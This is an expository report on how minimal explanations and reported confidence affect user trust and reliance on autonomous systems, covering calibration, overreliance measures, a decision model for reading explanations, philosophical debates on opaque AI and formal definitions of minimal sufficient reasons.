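# Minimal Explanations, Reported Confidence and User Trust in Autonomous Systems

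## The question and its terms

People often have to act on decisions that machines make or recommend. A driver lets the car steer, a radiologist reads a scan beside a model's diagnosis, and a programmer approves changes an AI agent proposes. Many of these systems report how likely they are to be right, and many can also give reasons, from a phrase to several pages long. Reading reasons takes time, so it would help if a brief explanation were enough whenever the system reports high confidence. But high reported confidence may also lead people to accept the system's errors.

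Take a scout robot that has just scanned a building in a hostile town. It reports: "I think the building is safe. I am 95% confident." Its human teammate can walk straight in, or can first spend about half a minute putting on protective gear. If there are gunmen or toxic chemicals inside, going in without the gear is fatal. (The scenario is adapted from the simulated missions that Wang, Pynadath and Hill built for *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016).)

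The robot is an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that chooses or recommends actions itself while a person can still accept, check or override them. The teammate is its user, the person who must act on the decision. An operator is a user whose job is to supervise the system.

The robot could support its verdict in several ways. The 95% is a confidence figure. Observations are what its sensors picked up: no trace of chemicals, no armed men on camera, friendly conversation on the microphone. Feature weights are numbers for how far each input moved the verdict. The camera image might count twice as much as the sound, for example. A written rationale is a paragraph of argument, of the kind language models produce, and may or may not match the computation behind the verdict. An action trace is a log of what the robot did: scanned the front room, scanned the kitchen, found the cellar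 locked, left. These differ in content as well as length. For example, the trace includes the locked cellar, which a user given only the 95% would have no reason to ask about.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions researchers still use, sorts information about an automated system into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) applies this scheme to robots and puts confidence levels under performance. It adds that a robot can be good at its task but bad at explaining it, so a user may also need to know how far to believe the explanation.

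A minimal explanation states the decision and, at most, its confidence and one short reason. The scout's report is a minimal explanation that omits the reason. A detailed explanation describes the evidence, features, steps or alternatives behind the decision. Both differ from a minimal sufficient reason, which is a formal term for a set of facts that guarantees the system's decision and would no longer do so if any fact were removed. Such a set can be long, and a minimal explanation need not contain one.

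### Calibrated confidence

Reported confidence is the probability, level or wording a system uses to convey how likely its decision is to be right. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that nine in ten of the decisions reported at 90% are right. A single report can't show whether a system is calibrated, because a building it calls safe at 90% confidence turns out to be either safe or unsafe. Checking calibration requires a record of many reports and their outcomes, such as 350 buildings that a scout called safe and soldiers then searched.

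| Reported confidence | Buildings called safe | Really safe: calibrated scout | Really safe: overconfident scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 (95%) | 150 (75%) |
| 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 65 (65%) |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 25 (50%) |

At the door, the two scouts' reports are worded identically. But of the 200 buildings that each scout reports as safe with 95% confidence, 10 are dangerous for the calibrated scout and 50 for the overconfident one. A confident error is a wrong decision that a system reports with high confidence. Calibration makes the number of confident errors predictable but does not eliminate them.

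Calibration also doesn't make a system accurate. In the user studies of *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the assistant with calibrated confidence was right on 71% of the problems and an overconfident one on 64%. Calibration can also be almost useless to the user. The calibrated scout is right about 300 of 350 buildings, or 86%. If it had reported 86% for every building, it would still count as calibrated, but the figure would not help the user tell one building from another.

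### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the act of following the system's decision, whatever the person's attitude. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, but other factors can also affect behaviour, such as workload, lack of time, or the user's confidence in their own judgment. A teammate who thinks poorly of the scout may still run in unprotected because someone is shooting at her, while another who trusts it completely may put the gear on because orders require it.

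Recent studies find that trust and reliance are connected, but only loosely. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often. Those who used the underlying evidence tended to score lower on trust, and those who used the AI's explanations tended to score higher. The effects were small, and the correlation doesn't show whether looking at evidence makes people wary or whether wary people are more likely to look at it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because they faced social barriers to asking a person that they didn't face with a machine.

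Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is. It differs from calibrated confidence, which means that the robot's stated confidence matches how often it is right about the buildings. One can exist without the other. For example, a user who has learned from experience to read the overconfident scout's 95% as 75% has calibrated trust in it, even though its confidence is badly calibrated.

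Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in capability barely change it. It has high functional specificity if it varies with the capabilities of the system's separate parts, so that a user who knows the scout's camera is faulty trusts its reports about chemicals but doubts its reports about gunmen. It has high temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. These distinctions matter for the 95% figure because a user with a sound view of the robot in general can still be wrong about it at this door. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter condition, on which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a reliable scout because of its pleasant voice fails this condition,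 even if their level of trust happens to be right.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) is the source of the standard terms for inappropriate reliance. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can show up as failures of monitoring or as biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, and it can promote both misuse and disuse. For single decisions, the usual terms are overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right.

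### How studies measure them

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. Wang, Pynadath and Hill gave participants a questionnaire after each mission and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for trust in the robot's ability. Such scores are easy to compare but hard to interpret. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research still records trust as one global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. Whether a score of 6 is too high or too low depends on how capable the robot is.

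The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, also called compliance, which is the share of the user's decisions that match the system's. A hypothetical example shows a serious defect in this measure. A scout gives verdicts on 100 buildings and gets 80 right. Three users each agree with 80 of its verdicts.

| User | Right verdicts followed (of 80) | Wrong verdicts followed (of 20) | Agreement | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
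|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 25% | 60 |
| C | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68 |

User A follows the robot whenever it is right and never when it is wrong. User B follows all of its bad advice and rejects a quarter of its good advice. User C follows the robot at the same rate as it is right, but chooses at random which advice to follow. All three follow the robot equally often, so their rate of agreement with it cannot distinguish them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the probability of following the system separately from the ability to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

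Splitting the decisions by whether the system was right partly solves this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The overall gain was real, but it gives no reason to think that the explanations helped anyone catch an error.

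A user who enters the building after reading the scout's report may have thought it safe anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that agreement alone does not show whether a user relied on the system or shared its judgment. Many experimenters therefore have the user answer first, then show the system's answer, then allow a revision. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, the measure is weight of advice, the distance the user moves toward the system's answer as a fraction of the initial distance between the two answers. Someone who puts the danger at 30%, reads the robot's 5% and settles on 10% has moved 20 of the 25 percentage points, a weight of 0.8.

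Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the system's answer when they began wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their own answer when they began right and the system was wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a multi-step design, and about half adopted these measures.

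Even overreliance rates can have different denominators, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given. Suppose a user initially disagrees with the scout about 40 buildings, the scout is right about 30 of them, and the user switches to the scout's answer every time. *Adjust for Trust* divides the 10 harmful switches by the 10 cases in which the scout was wrong, which gives 100%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides them by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 25%. The second formula gives a low rate for any system that is seldom wrong, even if users follow it blindly.

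Measures based on switching also miss errors that the user and the system share. If the teammate and the robot both think a dangerous building is safe, the teammate has no reason to switch, so the case isn't counted. Yet confident errors that the user already shares may be the hardest to catch. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

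Tracking what people accept is even harder with language models. A programmer may keep one function that an agent wrote, rewrite another and absorb the agent's general plan over an hour of back-and-forth. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that accept-or-reject measures fit such use poorly, and propose also recording how much of the output people adopt and whether they verify it.

### What an explanation might be enough for

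This report examines the claim that, when an autonomous system reports high confidence in a decision, users who receive a minimal explanation do as well as users who receive a detailed one. The claim has some initial appeal. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked people about a robot that helps clean a kitchen, and found that they wanted explanations when the robot did something surprising and preferred concise ones. But this is evidence about what people like, and "do as well" could mean at least four things.

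It could mean that people accept the explanation. The teammate is satisfied, trusts the scout and goes in, which could happen even if the scout were confidently lying. Trust scales, agreement rates and questionnaires measure this acceptance. The questionnaire in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), for example, asks whether an explanation has sufficient detail.

It could mean that the user decides correctly, measured by the share of right decisions or by their consequences. When reported confidence is high, the first measure can mislead an experimenter. If the calibrated scout reports 95% confidence that a building is safe at each of 200 doors, a teammate who always believes it is right 190 times, and no explanation can add more than 10. Suppose a detailed explanation lets her catch 5 of the 10 dangerous buildings but also makes her doubt 6 safe ones. Her score falls from 190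 to 189, even though she has avoided five fatal entries and only put on the gear unnecessarily six times, a trade anyone would accept.

Catching a confident error is therefore a separate test, measured by the overreliance rate among wrong decisions that the system reported with high confidence. The user needs something that looks different when the robot is wrong. A reported confidence of 95% looks the same whether the robot is right or wrong, but a log that shows a locked cellar might reveal the error if the teammate reads it and the verification cost, the time and effort of finding out whether the decision is right, is low enough that she checks.

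Finally, the explanation might have to let someone diagnose or repair the system. If the scout keeps missing gunmen because its camera is broken, lower confidence figures may keep the teammate alive without revealing that the camera is at fault. Wang, Pynadath and Hill write that their own robot's confidence figures may help teammates decide when to follow it but will not help them "diagnose or repair" it. For that, the user needs to know what each sensor reported.

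## Theory: when a confidence figure can stand in for reasons

Suppose the scout's report includes a detailed explanation, with the sensor readings and the log of rooms, which the teammate can open or ignore. She already has the decision and the confidence figure. Reading the explanation takes time and helps her only if it stops her from acting on an error. Whether she should read it therefore depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how often reading would reveal it.

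Let c be the reported confidence, and assume for now that it is calibrated, so the chance of an error is 1 − c. Acting on an error costs L. Reading costs r, in the same units, and exposes a share q of the errors in time to avoid them. If she skips the explanation, her expected loss is (1 − c)L. If she reads it, she pays r and still suffers the errors that reading misses, for a total of r + (1 − q)(1 − c)L. Reading is the better choice when

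q(1 − c)L > r.

If L = 1,000, q = 0.6 and r = 5, reading at c = 0.98 saves 0.6 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 12 on average. This is more than r, so she should read. At c = 0.995, reading saves only 3, so she should skip it. The break-even confidence is 1 − r/(qL), or about 0.992. A minimal explanation is enough above that figure, but the scout's 95% is well below it.

The break-even point moves a long way when the other numbers change:

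| Cost of an error (L) | Share of errors exposed (q) | Cost of reading (r) | Skip the explanation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 5 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 5 | 99.92% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 5 | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 50 | 91.7% |

So "high confidence" has no fixed meaning. A confidence of 98% is ample when an error costs 100 but too low when it costs 1,000. The confidence needed is also lower when explanations are poor. If reading them exposes only a tenth of the errors, the teammate can reasonably stop reading them once confidence reaches 95%.

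### What the calculation takes for granted

The teammate can only use the confidence she sees. If the scout reports 0.995 but is right just 95% of the time, she works out a saving of 3 and skips an explanation that would have saved her 30, or 25 after the cost of reading. (Whether people notice such a gap with experience is a matter for experiments with miscalibrated systems.)

Even when the confidence is calibrated, a user who never reads the explanations accepts 50 errors over 10,000 decisions at a confidence of 0.995. Reading every explanation would expose 30 of those errors and avoid 30,000 in losses, but it would cost 50,000, so skipping the explanations is still the better policy. If 50 errors are intolerable, perhaps because each is a death, then L, the loss per error, is set too low and the calculation should use a higher value.

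Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the two ways of judging this user outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. By the outcome-graded standard, each error she accepts is overreliance. By the strategy-graded standard, her reliance is appropriate if she followed the system when she could expect it to do better than she would. They prefer the strategy-graded standard, and give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, which is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong. For confident errors, though, a designer needs both standards, because accepting the 50 errors may be reasonable, but someone still has to know how many there are.

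The formula also leaves out correct decisions that a user rejects because an explanation made her doubt them. If she rejects a share f of correct decisions, at a cost of M each, the saving has to exceed r + fcM. Suppose she rejects one correct decision in five and each rejection costs 50. At c = 0.98, that adds 9.8 to the cost of reading, bringing it to 14.8. The saving is 12, so she would do better not to read.

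The value of q probably also varies with the level of confidence. If the scout is wrong because its camera cannot see into the cellar, it may report high confidence and produce a clean-looking explanation for the same reason. If reading exposes only a fifth of the errors made at 98% confidence, the saving drops from 12 to 4 and no longer justifies reading the explanation. Reading would then have little value because the explanation is weak, and the errors would remain.

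Finally, the user may have information the system lacks. Suppose the teammate has a warning, such as a tip from a neighbour, in 200 of the 10,000 cases, and 30 of the 50 errors fall among those 200. The robot reports 0.995 in every case and is calibrated overall. But it is right in only 85% of the cases with a warning, where reading saves 90, and in 99.8% of the others, where reading saves about 1. She should read in the 200 cases and skip the rest, even though the robot's figure is the same in both groups.

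### When calibrated confidence supports the wrong rule

In that example, the teammate's warning pointed in the right direction, so she could use common sense to combine it with the robot's confidence figure. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that common sense can fail even when the system's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

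The theorem concerns a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. The system reports its confidence that the patient would benefit, and the doctor has her own confidence, formed beforehand. A rational doctor is assumed to follow a monotone rule, meaning that if she would treat at one pair of confidence levels, she would also treat when both are at least as high. The theorem states that in infinitely many situations, every monotone rule is worse than some non-monotone rule, even though the system is calibrated and the doctor's own confidence rises with the true chance of benefit.

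The proof includes a small example. This version adds numbers, with 600 patients and both kinds of mistake treated as equally bad. The table shows how many patients in each group would benefit.

| Doctor's own confidence | System reports 40% | System reports 50% | System reports 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | no patients |
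| High | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The system is calibrated, since 120 of the 300 patients given a 40% chance of benefiting would benefit, as would 100 of the 200 given 50% and 80 of the 100 given 80%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the share who would benefit rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as she becomes more confident. The best rule treats the three groups in which 80 of 100 patients would benefit, and gets 480 of the 600 decisions right. But it requires treating patients at 50% when the doctor's confidence is medium and not treating them when it is high. Nobody would reasonably guess this rule from the two confidence figures. The best monotone rule treats both of the 50% groups and gets 420 decisions right.

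But calibration is an average over everyone who receives a given figure. The 50% here covers two different groups of patients, and the doctor's confidence ranks them in the wrong order. A more accurate model may not help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can remain even when the system reports the true probability given everything it can observe, because the doctor's confidence also depends on things the system can't observe.

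They call their remedy human-alignment. Confidence is aligned when the chance of a good outcome never falls as the system's and the user's confidence both rise. Calibrating the system separately for each level of the user's own confidence is one way to achieve this. In the example, the highly confident doctor would then see 20% instead of 50%, and the obvious rule would give all 480 correct decisions. However, the system needs her confidence level before it reports its own.

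This is an existence proof, and the paper calls the construction "very stylized". How often real tasks look like this is an empirical question. The paper examines 15,063 judgments by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was nearly perfect. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the paper urges caution about the comparison.

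For a later controlled experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence that it was red. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI. In the poorly aligned group, the experimenters biased the visible cards so that, when two piles had the same AI confidence, the one with fewer red cards tended to look redder. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned one. Adjusting the AI's confidence to suit the poorly aligned group, which directly tested the remedy, helped by only about 2 points.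 The larger difference came from changing the cards people saw, which also changed how misleading their own evidence was.

Alignment should also make a system easier to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure a learner's regret, the total shortfall between her decisions and the best possible ones. Without alignment, any learner can face situations where regret grows at least in proportion to √(|H|·|B|·T), where |H| is the number of levels of human confidence, |B| the number of levels of AI confidence and T the number of decisions. Under perfect alignment, a learner can keep regret to the order of √(|H|·T·log T), however many levels the AI uses. For example, a user with three levels of confidence and a system that reports whole percentages would otherwise have to learn about 300 separate cases, but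 with alignment she needs to learn only three cut-offs. Both results assume that she finds out after each decision what the right choice was, but a doctor who withholds treatment may never find out whether that was right.

These results all concern users who see only a confidence figure. Adding one short reason could serve the same purpose as alignment. Suppose the doctor is highly confident because of a blood test, and the system gives 50% because it has discounted that test as contaminated. If the system also displayed "blood test discounted: sample contaminated", she would know which of the two 50% groups her patient belongs to, which she could not learn from a long list of the other inputs.

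### Reasons a user can check

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They consider faithfulness to the system's actual reasoning, a goal of much explainable AI research, largely irrelevant to a single decision.

Their main example is a maze. An AI claims that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, the user must trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. By contrast, an AI might wrongly label a film review positive and highlight the phrases that most influenced it. Those phrases are complimentary, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights show why the AI chose its label but not whether the label is right, so the user has to read the whole review to find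 out.

The amount of explanation needed depends on the question. Fok and Weld suggest that 90% of the route might be enough to check that an exit is reachable. But if the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, a complete route to that exit proves very little, and the user needs the routes to all three. A route that goes through a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but the exit may still be reachable by another route. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, no explanation can settle the answer in advance.

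Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and mark whether each explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people given only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were published, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a judgment call.

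The argument also covers only single decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's abilities over time. In the decision model, an explanation could have a q near zero for the current decision and still be worth reading for what it teaches about later ones.

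In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. On their account, a user chooses between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer. Overreliance is then a choice that depends on how much effort checking takes, and explanations should reduce it when they make checking much easier.

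Explanations should matter most on hard tasks, because a user can check the answer to an easy one by solving it herself. In the earlier decision with c = 0.98 and L = 1,000, the expected loss from an error is 20. Suppose effort is measured in the same units as loss. If solving the problem takes 10 units of effort, the user will solve it and catch the errors without any explanation. If it takes 100, she won't try, but an explanation that takes 5 units to read can lead her to check an answer she would otherwise leave unchecked.

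Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time in the main studies. When the AI was wrong, the route in its explanation went through a wall.

In the first study, highlighting the AI's route made no detectable difference to overreliance on small mazes (10 × 10) or medium ones (25 × 25), but reduced it on large ones (50 × 50). The researchers had predicted an effect on the medium mazes too. The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". People overrelied more with the directions than with the highlights, and in exploratory comparisons the directions were no better than no explanation. Both formats contained the same route, so the difference came from the effort needed to read it.

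A third, exploratory study turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw this version. The blue also showed participants where the route was wrong, and a real system that could detect its own mistakes would not make them. The fourth study raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, and overreliance fell, as the model predicts for a higher L. In the fifth, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions.

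These results support the idea that people weigh the effort of reading, at least roughly. The role of confidence remains untested, because the AI in the mazes reported none. The explanations were also unusually good. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, so a careful reader could catch all of them. Few diagnostic models or AI agents produce explanations like that. In addition, the participants were crowdworkers with little to lose.

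### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation at all. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses versions by London (2019), Krishnan (2020) and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They differ in detail, but the combined argument runs roughly as follows:

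1. What justifies using a decision procedure is that it gives the right result often enough.
2. People can establish how often a system is right by testing it, without knowing why it gives each answer.
3. Some opaque systems are more accurate than the alternatives that can explain themselves.
4. Other jobs that explanations do, such as revealing discrimination, have substitutes.
5. So it is acceptable to use the opaque system without explanations, and insisting on them may do harm.

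London supports this with the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and trials were a better guide than theory. An explainable but less accurate system harms patients if it misses diagnoses that a more accurate one would catch. Durán and Jongsma supply the account of justified belief, which they call computational reliabilism. On this account, a doctor may believe a system's output because a reliable process produced it. Reliability here depends on expert knowledge and sound research practice as well as test scores. A program that predicted criminality from faces would not count as reliable, whatever its score, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality. Krishnan argues for the fourth premise on the grounds that auditors can find discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups,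 without looking inside the system.

Several studies cited by Buijsman cast doubt on the premise about accuracy. They found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so the choice between them may not arise as often as the argument suggests. The system's accuracy can also differ from that of the final decision, which a person usually makes. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. The theorem about calibrated confidence is relevant here too, because a user can know exactly how reliable a system is and still be unable to combine its answer with her own judgment. Krishnan suggests that the user needs to know only which features the system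 considered. Buijsman doubts this, since showing people feature weights has rarely improved their decisions.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, because a system saves nobody if doctors refuse to use it. This argument depends on what doctors will accept, so it would lose its force if they came to accept black boxes.

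All of these replies assume that outcomes are what count, and Buijsman concedes that they no longer hold if an opaque system leads to better final decisions anyway. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object instead to the opening premise. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, they distinguish being justified in believing an output from being justified in acting on it, and point out that Durán and Jongsma's main claim is about belief. A bank might be right to believe that an applicant will probably default and still owe her a reason for turning her down.

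Imagine two benefits offices that make equally few mistakes. One gives each rejected applicant a reason and the other gives only the decision. An applicant at the first office who learns that it counted her brother's income as hers can correct the record. At the second office she could only complain, and even if internal audits corrected just as many mistakes there, she would have no part in correcting them. Buijsman collects several accounts of what is wrong with withholding reasons. Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which means being able to plan around the rules and to contest mistakes. Lazar holds that power exercised over others through AI is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify its use to them, even when they use it well.

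Defenders of opaque systems can argue that publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases gives people enough to object to it. Buijsman accepts that this helps people challenge the system as a whole, but not the decision in their own case. He proposes requiring an explanation of the decision rather than of the system. Under this proposal, a caseworker may use an opaque system for support as long as she can justify the decision on grounds that don't depend on the system. This rules out jobs where a person merely approves the system's outputs.

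This duty is owed to the people a decision affects, who are often not the users. It also differs from the decision model in when reasons are needed. The benefits applicant needs a reason she can contest, but the caseworker does not have to read a detailed explanation before every decision for her to get one. An office could let caseworkers act on minimal explanations when confidence is high and keep full reasons on file for anyone who asks. The teammate at the door, however, is both the user and the person at risk, so a reason that reaches her after she has gone in is too late.

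## Formal definitions of a minimal explanation

Since reading takes time, a designer has reason to cut an explanation as far as it will go. Computer scientists have worked out exact definitions of how far that is. The simplest apply to a system with a fixed rule. Take a car that brakes if there is an obstacle (O) and either the obstacle is near (N), or the road is wet (W) and the speed is high (S):

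brake = O and (N or (W and S))

Suppose all four facts are true, so the car brakes. A set of these facts is sufficient if it guarantees braking whether or not the others are true. {O, N} is sufficient because the car brakes for a near obstacle at any speed and on any road. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any fact from it would make it insufficient. {O, N, W} is sufficient but not minimal, because it would still guarantee braking without W. The two minimal sufficient reasons here are {O, N} and {O, W, S}. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Procedure without Judgment* that minimal sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations or prime implicants.

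A simple procedure finds one of these reasons. It starts with all four facts and goes through them one at a time, dropping each fact if the remaining ones still guarantee braking. If the order is O, N, W, S, then O has to stay, but N can go because the wet road and high speed are enough without it. W and S then have to stay, so the result is {O, W, S}. The reverse order gives {O, N}. A minimal reason therefore has no unnecessary facts, but it may not be the shortest one.

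The difficulty of finding the shortest explanation depends on the type of model. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) summarise the known results in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*. Finding the shortest explanation is quick for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. It is NP-hard for decision trees, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and harder still for neural networks.

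Language models are unreliable at finding even a minimal reason. Arunkumar and colleagues built a nine-rule policy that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests. They showed models a request and the decision, but not the policy. The models could query the policy with altered requests and check whether a set of facts was sufficient. Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact minimal sufficient reason in 58% of 120 cases, and a quarter of its answers weren't sufficient. Telling it to remove any fact the decision didn't need raised the 58% to 75%. A short rationale from a language model may therefore leave out a fact the decision depended on, even when the model has the tools to check.

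### Settling for a high probability

A full guarantee can require a long list of facts, so researchers also use a weaker standard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a set of facts as δ-sufficient if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when those facts are fixed and the others vary at random. Setting δ to 1 gives the strict definition.

Suppose the car's other facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false. Given only O, the car fails to brake if N is false (probability 1/2) and W and S are not both true (probability 3/4). That happens with probability 3/8, so {O} gives braking with probability 0.625. The same method gives the rest:

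| Facts stated | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3125 |
| O | 0.625 |
| O, W | 0.75 |
| O, N | 1 |
| O, W, S | 1 |

The length of the shortest explanation depends on the required probability. At 0.6, "obstacle" is enough. At 0.7 or higher, the shortest explanation has two facts, and {O, N} is sufficient for any required probability. If the car's display can't show distance, the designer needs {O} at 0.6, {O, W} at 0.7 and {O, W, S} at 0.9.

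An explanation can be much shorter if it only has to hold with very high probability instead of certainty. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, one with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1. The model answers yes if the weights of the yes inputs total at least 1,250. When every input is yes, an explanation that guarantees the answer must include 251 inputs, the one with weight 1,000 and any 250 others. If only the input with weight 1,000 is fixed and the others are set at random, the answer is still yes with probability at least 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 will be yes and only 250 are needed.

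These probabilities depend on how the unstated facts vary. If nine obstacles in ten are near, the probability of braking given {O} is 0.925 instead of 0.625, even though the car and its rule are the same. A designer who assumes the wrong traffic conditions can therefore judge an explanation nearly sufficient when it isn't.

δ is the probability that the system would decide the same way in other cases that share the stated facts, not the system's confidence. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who wants a 0.95-sufficient reason for a refused loan, meaning a short profile such that the bank would refuse 95% of the applicants who fit it. A reason can meet this standard even if all of those refusals are wrong.

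### Explaining a sequence of actions

A robot's action often makes sense only in light of what happens later. A Markov decision process models decisions of this kind. At each step, the system takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Solving the process produces a policy, which assigns to each state the action with the highest expected total reward.

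Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, call an explanation sufficient if it proves that the recommended action is best, and minimal if it does so with the fewest terms. Each term is the reward for an outcome multiplied by the expected number of times the system will reach it. The proof uses the lowest possible reward for any term the explanation leaves out.

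Suppose a delivery robot takes the lift, which is worth 10 in total: 6 for arriving on time, 3 for saving battery and 1 for avoiding crowds. The lowest possible reward for each is zero. If the best alternative is worth 5, the reward for arriving on time is enough to prove that the lift is better. If the alternative is worth 8, the proof must also include the reward for saving battery, and if it is worth 9.5, the proof must include all three rewards.

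Khan and colleagues found this pattern in a system that decides when to prompt people with dementia as they wash their hands and explains those decisions to carers. Across 382 starting states, no explanation needed more than 6 of the 19 available terms. On average, the second-best action was worth 51% as much as the best where two terms were enough, and 68% as much where four were needed.

Long explanations of this kind are often the least worth reading. When the alternative is worth 9.5, the robot needs its longest proof, but a wrong choice between the two actions loses only 0.5. This assumes that the robot's estimates are right, which the proof can't establish. Khan and colleagues also showed explanations from a course-advising system to 37 students. In 69% of cases the students said they needed more information, largely because the model ignored factors like their interests and career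 plans. The explanations were sufficient to prove that the advice was best according to the model, but that was not what the students wanted to know.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) represents the effects of an action as a causal chain leading to the system's goals. A complete explanation gives the whole chain, and a minimally complete explanation gives only its first and last links.

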